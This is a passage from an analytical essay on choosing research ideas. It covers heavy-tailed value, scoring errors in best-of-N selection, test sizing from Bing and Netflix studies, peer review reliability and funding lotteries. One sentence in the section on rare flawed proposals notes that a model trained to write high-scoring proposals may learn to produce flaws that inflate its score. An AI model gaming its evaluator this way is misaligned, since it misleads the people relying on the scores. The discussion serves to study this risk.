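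In the second theorem, the error has a light tail, which here means that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t rises, as it does for the normal distribution. If value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected proposals then grows without limit as t rises.

If the value instead has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, very high scores come almost entirely from high values. A comment on *How much do you believe your results*, a post about choosing between charitable interventions, uses this to argue that the winner's curse hardly matters when quality is fat-tailed. For example, if the best intervention is ten standard deviations better than the mean, normally distributed error makes little difference to its estimate.

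That argument works well for experiments that average many measurements, because their errors are roughly normal and don't grow with the value of the idea. It works less well for judgements of written proposals. Someone who overestimates a proposal probably does so by some multiple of its value, so the error for a very promising proposal can be huge. If these errors were negligible, reviewers would almost always find the best proposals. A later section examines how often they do.

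Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They examined scores for 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. However, these models scored short texts, so the results provide little evidence about the errors in scores for research proposals.

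### Are error and value independent?

Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the value, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems to be false in practice. A judge may find original proposals harder to assess than mediocre ones, or overrate ideas that resemble past successes. The consequences depend on how the error is related to the value.

Errors that multiply the value are fairly harmless to hard filtering, even when the error is heavy-tailed. In the lognormal example with σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.6, the score is the true value times a lognormal factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. The error, meaning the score minus the value, has a very heavy tail, but each extra standard deviation of the score multiplies the expected value by about 2.5, however high the score. If we instead added an independent lognormal error with the same spread to the value, the first theorem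 would apply and extreme selection would fail.

Errors that are larger for mediocre proposals can be much worse, even if they are normal and zero on average. Suppose value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on proposals within one standard deviation of the mean, and no errors on any others. A proposal can score 8 by having a true value of 8, which practically never happens, or by having a value of 1 and an error of 7, which is 3.5 standard deviations and far more likely. With enough candidates, the winner will almost always be a mediocre proposal with a value of at most 1. If the judge made the larger errors on every proposal, the winner's expected value would keep growing with the number of candidates, so being more accurate on the best proposals makes extreme selection worse here.

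*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for values within fixed limits. If the errors are normal but their spread depends on the value, then as the number of candidates grows, the winner's value approaches the level where scores are noisiest. If the worst proposals have the noisiest scores, best-of-N selection does worse than choosing at random once N is large enough. In one of the paper's simulations, selection became harmful at the top of the score range even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

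### Rare, badly overrated proposals

Even if nearly all scoring errors are light-tailed, a few may be heavy-tailed. A model might give a very high score to a proposal that contains a false claim the model can't check, or that matches a pattern it overvalues. Gui and colleagues show that when value has an upper limit, any heavy-tailed component in the error, however small, eventually brings the winner's expected value back to the average of the pool, though a smaller component takes longer to do so.

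A simplified example shows why adding candidates can first raise and then lower the expected value of the top-scoring proposal. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 has a flaw that puts its score above all normal scores, and that these flawed proposals are of average value. For the rest, values and scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ = 0.6. With 100 candidates, there is a 10% chance that a flawed one wins, and the winner's expected value is 1.36 standard deviations above the mean. This peaks at 1.37 with about 130 candidates. With 1,000, the chance that a flawed one wins is 63%, and the expected value falls to 0.72. With 10,000, a flawed proposal wins almost every time, so the winner's expected value is barely above the mean.

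If only one proposal in 10,000 is flawed, the peak comes at about 900 candidates. In both cases, the peak comes well before the pool is large enough to contain one flawed proposal on average, because by then the benefit of each additional candidate is tiny.

Flawed proposals do less harm to a laboratory that tests a shortlist than to one that tests only the top-scoring proposal, because they take up only some of the shortlist's places. The table repeats the lognormal example with σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.6, and gives the average value of the selected proposals as a multiple of the pool's average.

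| Selection rate | No flawed proposals | One flawed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.3% | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.2% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 14.2 | 1.0 |

At a selection rate of 1%, flawed proposals make up a tenth of those selected and do little harm. At 0.1%, they make up all of them, and the filter does no better than random selection. The selection rate should therefore stay several times higher than the share of flawed proposals. That share may rise if developers train a model to write proposals that score well, because the model may learn to produce the flaws that raise the score.

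These failures are hard to see in advance. Best-of-N selection depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of scores. With 64 candidates, for example, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top share δ of scores has almost no effect until N approaches 1/δ. A trial with 100 proposals can therefore go well and still provide almost no evidence about what will happen with 100,000.

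So far, such failures have been rare in tests on real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five types of task, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing computer programs. For three reward models, choosing the top-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 8 to 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the combinations at risk about as well as a measure based only on the top scores. But 32 answers per question are too few to reveal a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000.

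Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the share of known bad answers that score above each level, with the share on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, as normal errors are, the curve keeps getting steeper. A straight line means harder selection will eventually stop helping, and a curve that flattens out means it will eventually hurt. A laboratory could do the same with proposals it has tested and found worthless, but it would need thousands of them to detect a flaw as rare as one in 1,000.

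## Few thorough tests or many cheap ones

A laboratory also has to decide how accurate its tests should be. With the same budget, it could run ten experiments that can detect small improvements, or a thousand that can detect only very large ones. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) analysed this choice for companies that test changes to their websites. It found that the better choice depends on the tail index of the ideas' true quality, with the dividing line at 3.

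### Why the dividing line is 3

In their model, a firm has a list of ideas and a fixed number of users to test them on. An idea's quality is how much it would improve the product, and it can be negative. The firm doesn't know the quality of any one idea, but it knows from past experiments how quality varies across ideas. Testing an idea on n users gives an estimate of its quality with a normally distributed error. The standard deviation of that error (the standard error) is e/√n, where e is the noise from a single user. The firm then adopts every idea whose expected quality, given its test result, is positive. Its payoff is the total quality of the ideas it adopts.

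If the average idea is slightly harmful, the firm won't adopt anything untested, so a test is valuable only if it might change the firm's mind. If doubling the users in a test more than doubles its value, the firm should concentrate its users on a few ideas. If doubling them less than doubles the value, it should spread them out. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an earlier draft of the paper, give a short argument for where the change happens:

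1. Suppose the firm adopts only ideas that measure at least 5 standard errors above the average.
2. It will then almost certainly adopt every idea whose true quality is more than 7 standard errors above the average, or 7e/√n.
3. Under a power law with tail index α, the total value of ideas above a level x is proportional to x^(−(α−1)).
4. Substituting 7e/√n for x makes the value of a test proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

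The exponent (α−1)/2 equals 1 when α is 3. The cut-offs of 5 and 7 affect only the constant, so changing them would not move the dividing line.

If the firm divides its users equally among I ideas, the total value is proportional to I^((3−α)/2). Testing twice as many ideas with half as many users each therefore raises the total by 68% at α = 1.5 and by 19% at α = 2.5, but lowers it by 29% at α = 4. Running more, smaller tests helps when the tail is very heavy because most of the value is in ideas so good that even a small test reveals them. With a thinner tail, a small test almost never produces a result strong enough to overturn the firm's low expectations.

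The full theorem confirms this for small tests, provided α is above 1 and the average idea is harmful. For very large tests, the benefit of adding data diminishes however heavy the tail is, because the extra data only helps to judge ideas whose quality is close to zero, where mistakes do little harm. The advice to concentrate on a few ideas therefore applies only when α is above 3 and data are scarce. The tail indices for citations lie on both sides of 3, while those for financial returns are well below it.

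### A strict rule after a small test

Testing many ideas briefly works only if the firm then rejects most of the apparent successes. As tests get smaller, a result must be more standard errors above zero to justify adoption. The required number of standard errors rises slowly, but the standard error also grows, so the measured gain the firm should require rises quickly.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculate thresholds for Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a typical test has 20 million users. If a 0.01% improvement would just cover the cost of adopting an idea, Bing should adopt it only if the result is at least 2.39 standard errors above zero, which is a measured gain of about 0.05%. With 200,000 users and the same distribution of idea quality, the threshold would be about 2.7 standard errors, or a measured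 gain of about 0.6%. The rounded-button result was about 2.1 standard errors above zero, so it would have missed both thresholds.

The threshold depends heavily on how much effort adoption takes. If it takes none, Bing should accept results as little as 0.47 standard errors above zero in a typical test, because most of the mistakes are tiny. In research, adopting a result usually means spending months building on it, so the stricter thresholds are more relevant. Multiplying the effort by five raises the threshold only from 2.39 to 3.61, since a result that far above zero is much more likely to be a real success than luck.

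For a heavy-tailed pool, the model therefore recommends a light filter before testing and a strict one afterwards.

### The evidence from Bing

The 2018 draft analysed 1,466 Bing experiments, after further cleaning reduced the set from 1,505. The main measure of quality was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The average measured change was 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest gain was 1.525%. After allowing for measurement error, Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail index of 1.15. The 2019 paper uses 1.31. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing blog post, quotes a later version of the study in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

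Because the tail is so heavy, Azevedo and colleagues estimate in the draft that a test with 1 million users captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million. If Bing had 20 times as many equally good ideas, splitting each test into 20 would therefore produce 15 times as much value. But Bing's engineers propose only about a thousand ideas a year, so the researchers also considered testing just 20% more ideas with the same number of users. This would raise the total gain by about 18.5% according to the draft, and by 17.05% according to the later version quoted in the blog post. In the later version, they also find that testing more ideas would be worthwhile even if each experiment had fixed costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

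The extra ideas could come from dropping a filter. In some parts of Bing, people rate the effects of a change before it goes to an online test, and about 20% of ideas fail this review. The draft concludes that Bing could run 20% more experiments by ending the review, though the increase would be 25% if a fifth of all ideas fail. A preliminary analysis suggested that the ratings hardly predicted the online results, so the rejected ideas might be as good as the rest.

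This is the weakest part of the evidence. It comes from anecdotes and one area of Bing, and nobody tested the rejected ideas online. Ratings can identify the worst ideas well even if they predict little among the ideas that passed. Azevedo and colleagues wrote in the draft that simple changes could "dramatically increase innovation productivity", but left "dramatically" out of the published abstract.

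Azevedo and colleagues warn that faults in experiments can make the results look heavy-tailed. For example, if a website redirects users to the new version of a page, the page loads more slowly and seems worse than it is. Other faults put different kinds of users in the two groups. The researchers removed every experiment that showed signs of such problems, but the tail estimate depends mostly on a few extreme results, so any faults remaining in those results would matter most.

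They also warn against extrapolating the Bing results to newer products or to very different settings, such as programmes against poverty. Even within Bing, the answer depended on the measure. For two measures of long-term use, which the engineers considered more important, the estimated tail indices were about 4 and 3.8, which would favour large tests. These estimates are imprecise because few changes had a detectable effect on long-term use. A research laboratory could face the same problem if many ideas improve a benchmark but few have lasting value.

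### When quality is normally distributed

A normal distribution has a much thinner tail than any power law, so we might expect a few large tests to work best when the value of ideas is normally distributed. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for the value of a test in this case. As a test gets larger, its value at first rises faster than its size and then more slowly, so an intermediate size is the most efficient.

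In their example, a firm has 1,000 business units, such as shops, where it can test an idea. Ideas reduce revenue by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the noise from a single unit is 30 points. The example covers only one idea, but the formula also gives the total gain if the firm divides its units equally among several.

| Ideas tested | Units per idea | Total expected gain in revenue |
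|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.6% |
| 27 | 37 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.2% |

Testing 27 ideas is almost nine times as good as testing one very thoroughly. But spreading the units over 200 ideas wastes nearly all of them. This wouldn't happen under a power law with a tail index below 3.

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, applied this approach to Netflix, modelling its past results with normal distributions. Netflix's tests typically had several million users each. With 250 million users to allocate and no cost per test, the best plan was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix was running. With a fixed cost per test, the best number was still at least several times the current one in every case they tried. So a company can be running too few tests even if the quality of its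 ideas isn't heavy-tailed. However, the calculation assumes that Netflix could find many more ideas of the same quality, and Sudijono and colleagues acknowledge that the additional ideas might be worse.

Their threshold for adoption is much more lenient than usual. When the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the firm should require the same minimum gain as in Hu and Tang's rule for self-improving AI systems. This minimum is small if the average idea does little harm. For a Netflix test with 5 million users, the best cut-off was a p-value closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. The 0.05 cut-off would be right if adopting an idea cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers.

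Sudijono and colleagues suggest a higher standard of evidence for results that will guide future ideas. A company can adopt a harmless new button on weak evidence, but it needs stronger evidence before redesigning its whole website around the supposed reason the button worked.

### Set-up costs and faulty experiments

Bing can add an experiment to its existing platform, but a research project usually needs code, equipment or data before it produces any result. Suppose each test costs F to set up and the laboratory spends a further n on measurement. A budget B then pays for B/(F + n) tests, and by the argument above, the value of each is proportional to n^((α−1)/2). For α between 1 and 3, the total is highest when

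n = F(α − 1)/(3 − α)

If setup costs $3,000, the laboratory should spend $1,000 on measurement at α = 1.5, $3,000 at α = 2 and $9,000 at α = 2.5. Even with a heavy tail, it makes little sense to spend weeks building an experiment and then run it too briefly to learn anything. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes the tests remain noisy enough for the earlier argument to hold.

The model also assumes that errors are normally distributed and shrink as the test grows. This is reasonable for an average over millions of users, but less so for a research pilot, where a bug or a badly tuned baseline can produce a huge apparent gain that more runs of the same code would reproduce. A result 5 standard errors above zero may then be more likely to come from a mistake than from a breakthrough, so a strict filter after a pilot should include an independent check of the code and the baseline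 as well as a high threshold.

The people running tests can also distort the results. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that most of this literature assumes a single experimenter, whereas companies often delegate tests to employees with their own interests. An employee whose pay or reputation depends on successful ideas may prefer a lenient threshold, or repeat a small test until the idea passes.

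### Overlapping ideas

Azevedo and colleagues add up the gains from all adopted ideas, but research ideas often compete. A company training a language model can use only one of ten new optimizers, so finding a second good one adds little. When Sudijono and colleagues assumed that Netflix could adopt only one of the ideas it tested, the best number of tests was far smaller. Testing too few ideas missed good ones, while testing too many made the results so noisy that the top-scoring idea was likely to owe its lead to luck, a problem known as the winner's curse.

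Many ideas can also fail for the same reason. If fifty proposals depend on the same false assumption, testing all of them wastes most of the budget, while one good test of the assumption could rule them all out. A laboratory should therefore group similar proposals before deciding how many to test.

### Testing in stages

A laboratory can run small pilots first, then larger tests of only the most promising ideas, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Schmit et al. (2019), in *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-Rich Regime*, studied this problem for an experimenter with plenty of ideas but few samples. Conventional tests with a high chance of detecting an effect can be very wasteful in this setting, because every sample used on one idea could have gone to another. According to Sudijono and colleagues, the best strategy for finding successes quickly is close to running many short, imprecise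 tests in sequence.

The benefit depends on the pilots' cost and accuracy. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 proposals and a budget of 1,000 units, and each thorough test costs 100 units. The proposals' values are lognormal with σ = 1.5. A score based on the written proposal has ρ = 0.3, a pilot has ρ = 0.6, and their errors are independent. The table shows the total value of the ideas that reach a thorough test, in multiples of the average proposal's value.

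| Plan | Pilot costs 1 unit | Pilot costs 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| No pilots: the 10 highest-scoring proposals get a thorough test | 30 | 30 |
| Pilot a random selection, then test the best 5 thoroughly | 38 (500 pilots) | 23 (100 pilots) |
| Pilot the highest-scoring proposals, then test the best 5 thoroughly | 48 (500 pilots) | 43 (100 pilots) |

When pilots are expensive, the written score is worth keeping even though it is weak, because using it to choose which proposals get a pilot nearly doubles the value. Bing's experience is consistent with this, because its ratings may have been worth even less than this score and its online tests were cheap to add.

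### Reviewers with limited time

Reading proposals is also a kind of test, and it takes reviewers' time. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied selection under time pressure by having 148 three-person teams of university students design products. Each team had 15 minutes to collect ideas and another 15 to select and develop the best.

Teams with an AI assistant during the first stage had about 20 ideas when selection began, compared with about four for teams without AI. They cut these to fewer than three proposals, and experts rated their work 4.88 for creativity on average, compared with 4.39 for teams without AI. Teams that had the assistant only during selection submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but their average rating of 4.52 was not detectably higher than that of teams without AI. Huang and colleagues argue that late ideas were submitted without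 being compared with the others. A panel of ten language models detected the benefit of having AI but not the disadvantage of getting it late.

The teams handled five times as many ideas in the same selection time, but 20 short ideas are still few enough to compare. A laboratory with thousands of proposals may not have time to read them properly. Suppose its reviewers have 100 hours to choose ten proposals. Their ρ is 0.6 when they spend an hour on each proposal, and halving the reading time doubles the variance of their errors. With σ = 1.5 again, the results are as follows.

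| Proposals | Reading time for each | ρ | Average value of the ten selected, relative to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours | 0.73 | 3.0× |
| 100 | 1 hour | 0.60 | 3.5× |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 0.23 | 2.4× |
| 10,000 | 36 seconds | 0.07 | 1.5× |

The best number to read is between 100 and 200. Reviewers with 10,000 proposals would do better to read 150 at random and ignore the others than to skim them all. The disadvantage of skimming may be smaller in practice, because some errors of judgement don't shrink however long a reviewer spends on a proposal. But generating more proposals helps these reviewers only if a screening method that takes less effort than their own reading can pick out the ones worth their time.

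## How well expert reviewers predict which research will succeed

The earlier calculations treated ρ, the predictive validity of a score, as known. We can estimate it from peer review, because conferences and funding agencies have collected expert scores for decades, and much of the research they scored is now old enough to judge by its results.

### Two committees, the same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice asked two independent committees to judge the same papers. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, estimate that half of the variation in the 2014 scores reflects opinions that other reviewers don't share, even after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers.

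By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that its reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found no sign of this when they repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

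The committees agreed even less on which papers to highlight. One chose 29 for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee highlighted, 26 were rejected by the other committee. Random choices would have produced an overlap of about one paper, and choosing the highest-scoring papers would have produced an overlap of about seven, given the correlation between the committees' scores. These numbers are small, and the organisers also considered how broad an audience a paper would interest, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers agree less about the best papers than about others.

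Much of reviewers' agreement about weak work could arise by chance, because they reject most submissions. When one NeurIPS committee rejected a paper, the other would have rejected it too about 85% of the time, but random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 77%. Chance may also explain much of the gap in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, in which pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of poorer grant applications but only 33–35% of top-scoring ones.

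The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If the committees' errors were independent, the correlation between one committee's score and a paper's true quality could be no higher than the square root of these figures, or about 0.75. It could be far lower, because reviewers can agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly because both choose papers by the number of references.

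Knowing a paper well doesn't seem to help people judge it much better. In a survey of NeurIPS authors, co-authors ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution and disagreed with each other about a third of the time. Under the earlier conversion from pairwise accuracy, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, no higher than the correlation between two committees of outside reviewers.

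### Grant reviewers and range restriction

Grant reviewers have a harder task, since they judge research before anyone has done it. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 43 reviewers scoring 25 real proposals. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no more alike than scores for different proposals. The estimated reliability of a single score, measured as the correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal, was 0 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14).

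However, the NIH had funded all 25 proposals, some immediately and some after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains that studying only good proposals lowers reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Those differences shrink while the reviewers' errors stay the same size, an effect called range restriction. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications that included weak ones, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only about the best two-thirds of the applications, reliability fell to zero.

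That drop exaggerates the problem, because the best applications were picked using the same ratings whose reliability was then measured. Pier and colleagues' proposals had been selected by different reviewers. If those reviewers had selected the top 18% purely by an average score with a reliability of 0.61, the reliability of a new reviewer's score would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21. This is still above Pier and colleagues' interval, so range restriction probably explains much of their result, but perhaps not all.

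Other large datasets give similar or lower figures for a single reviewer. At ICLR 2023, another machine learning conference, the scores of pairs of reviewers had a correlation of 0.36, according to *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025). *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. These funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, perhaps because they received more complex applications or noticed more to argue about. There are exceptions. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of the European Union's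 Marie Curie grants.

Discussion makes reviewers look more reliable than they are, because members of a panel come to agree with each other but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which a measure of agreement within panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67 after their members talked. The same measure between panels was −0.05.

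### Do better scores predict better results?

Economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, and lower is better. Among grants from the same field and year, those with a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) received 20% fewer citations on average. The difference was still 15% when Li and Agha also controlled for the applicant's publications, past grants and institution, so reviewers could see something in the proposals that wasn't on the applicant's CV.

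Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variance in citations. Given one grant with citations above the median and one below, the score ranked them correctly 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

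These findings are compatible because, when outcomes are very unequal, a score can explain almost none of the variance and still predict a noticeable difference in the average. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 20% difference is therefore about 58 citations, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and squaring a tenth gives the share of variance explained, 1%.

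Range restriction also lowers Fang and colleagues' figure. The table shows the correlation researchers would observe if they could follow only the best-scoring proposals, assuming scores and outcomes are jointly normal.

| Correlation among all proposals | Top 50% funded | Top 20% funded | Top 10% funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

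Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among funded grants, which implies about 0.19 among all applications. Nobody can check the second figure directly, because the rejected proposals were never funded. Their practical point still holds after this correction. An agency that funds the top 10% must choose among applications that are mostly good, and scores predict success only weakly within that group.

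Even so, reviewers' scores help identify research that will be cited more. In Li and Agha's comparison within fields and years, each one-point improvement in percentile score goes with about 2% more citations. Funding the better-scored half of the applications in the top 20%, instead of a random half, would therefore raise average citations by about 11%.

### Recognising the very best

If the value of research is heavy-tailed, reviewers' ability to recognise exceptional work matters most. Li and Agha found encouraging evidence that they can. Grants scored one standard deviation worse produced 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%, a larger drop than for citations overall. Scores were most strongly related to the number of these papers among the best-scored grants. Grants near percentile 0, the best score, produced about 0.05 more of them each than grants near percentile 10, enough to double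 the average number. Between percentiles 20 and 30, the score made almost no difference.

Unlike most studies, this one is large enough to provide some evidence about very rare successes. But 44% of the grants were renewals of existing projects, so reviewers could often see how the work was going. They may also have recognised strong laboratories in ways the controls didn't capture. The data also contain no rejected proposals, so they can't show how many breakthroughs the NIH turned down.

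Cortes and Lawrence counted citations for the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and for 680 rejected papers that they could trace. The correlation between reviewers' scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the accepted ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

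Range restriction, which lowers correlations within a narrow band of scores, accounts for part of this contrast too. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with log citations across all submissions, we'd expect about 0.22 among the bottom three-quarters and 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed correlation in the top quarter is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is about two standard errors below what we'd expect. This is some evidence that scores predict less at the top, but it is much weaker than it looks from the raw correlations. Acceptance itself may also increase citations, and nearly half of the rejected papers are missing from the data.

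Among accepted papers, two other ratings correlated more strongly with citations than the quality score did. Reviewers' guesses about whether a paper could have a major impact correlated at 0.16 with log citations, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use.

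Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review and concludes that it is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Kolarz (2026), in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, agrees that reviewers can identify weak proposals, but thinks they also recognise the very best ones and that their decisions are arbitrary mainly in the upper middle. The NIH data fit Kolarz's view better, while the NeurIPS highlights fit Boudreau's.

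A correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between reviewers' scores and later citations seems a reasonable estimate for the calculations in earlier sections. If half of the variance in log impact comes from execution and luck, as assumed before, the correlation between scores and the value of the ideas themselves would be about 0.3 to 0.4. An agency that funds one proposal in ten would then do perhaps twice as well as a lottery among all applicants.

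### Forecasting replications

Experts are better at predicting whether a published result will replicate. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price is a forecast of the probability of success. Michael Gordon, Anna Dreber and colleagues pooled data from four such projects in 2021, covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of which replicated. The markets predicted the right outcome for 73% of the findings. Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the average answers in a simple survey.

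These forecasters had an easier job than grant reviewers. They could read a finished paper, including its p-value, which is informative by itself. Their forecasts also combined many opinions, and they had to predict only whether an effect was real, not how much it would matter. Distrusting surprising claims is a good strategy in such a market but a poor way to choose research, for the reasons given in the section on replication. So the 73% shows that researchers can spot doubtful results, but it doesn't measure how well they recognize great ideas.

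### Are reviewers biased against novelty?

In a grant competition that Harvard Medical School ran as an experiment, randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Those scores may have been justified, since novel projects may fail more often, but the experiment did not track how the projects turned out. Li and Agha's results suggest that reviewers don't penalise potentially transformative work, since doing so should have made them worse at predicting the most cited papers, not better. But the study's data would not include proposals that reviewers considered too strange to fund.

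The way agencies combine reviewers' scores may also put novel proposals at a disadvantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically use a simple average, while novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose one proposal gets 7 out of 10 from all three reviewers, and another gets 10, 10 and 1. Both average 7. If each extra point doubles a proposal's value, and each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the second proposal's expected value is more than five times the first's.

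This argument is weak because it assumes that each reviewer may be exactly right. Reviewer reliability is about 0.3, so most disagreement about a typical proposal is probably error, and a rule that rewards disagreement would often reward a careless reviewer. Asking the reviewers why they disagree would make more sense. At NeurIPS in 2021, some committees reached different decisions because one had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

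### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, an agency could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the clearly weak proposals and the agency draws the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced one in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could do the same with the top 20% of its applications. A partial lottery would save reviewers time and reduce the influence of favouritism on funding.

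The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, began testing a lottery alongside ordinary selection in 2017. In each round, its staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. Every application the jury considered fundable, including its favourites, then entered a draw for further grants. Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026) report in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* that the projects chosen by the jury and those chosen by lottery produced similar numbers of publications and patent applications. The foundation also funded more women and early-career researchers. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* adds that later funding and careers were also very similar, and that jury members who had doubted the lottery came to support it.

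This is better evidence than a comparison of funded grants, because the lottery funded proposals that the jury had passed over. But the trial was small. Four rounds, for example, would give only 60 to 80 projects in each group. If outcomes vary as much as citations to NIH grants do, a trial of that size would reliably detect a difference only if the jury's typical project were almost twice as productive as the lottery's. A random group of 70 also has only about an even chance of containing any project from the best 1%, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the jury could recognise one.

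In another trial at the foundation, a conventional panel and the applicants, who reviewed each other's work, judged the same 140 proposals. The panel chose 11 and the applicants chose 10, but only three proposals were on both lists, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. That is more than the 0.8 expected by chance, but most of the chosen proposals were still picked by only one group.

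The strongest objection to a lottery comes from Li and Agha's results. If scores are most informative at the very top, a draw among the top 20% of proposals discards the best information reviewers have. By the estimate above, it would lose about a tenth of the citations. Funding the few clear favourites outright and drawing only among the proposals in the middle avoids much of this loss. Some researchers also object that a lottery offends their sense of merit and could damage public trust in science funding.

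Drawing lots before the review saves more time. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a large German funder that drew applications at random and had experts review only those. The estimated cost was 68% lower than for conventional review, and around half of the applicants preferred the new procedure. A lottery at this stage is as likely to discard an exceptional proposal as a poor one. That may still be better than having reviewers with limited time skim every proposal, as in the earlier example.

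## AI-generated proposals: how varied they are and how well they can be ranked

Peer reviewers choose among proposals by many different people. A language model can write thousands of proposals for a single laboratory, but they may resemble one another far more than proposals from thousands of researchers would. The gain from filtering them therefore depends on both how many distinct ideas the pool contains and how accurate the scores are.

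### Thousands of drafts, far fewer ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. They gave the model the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. To find duplicates, they turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and treated two ideas as the same if their similarity was above 0.8 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct, and by the end the model was adding almost no new ones.

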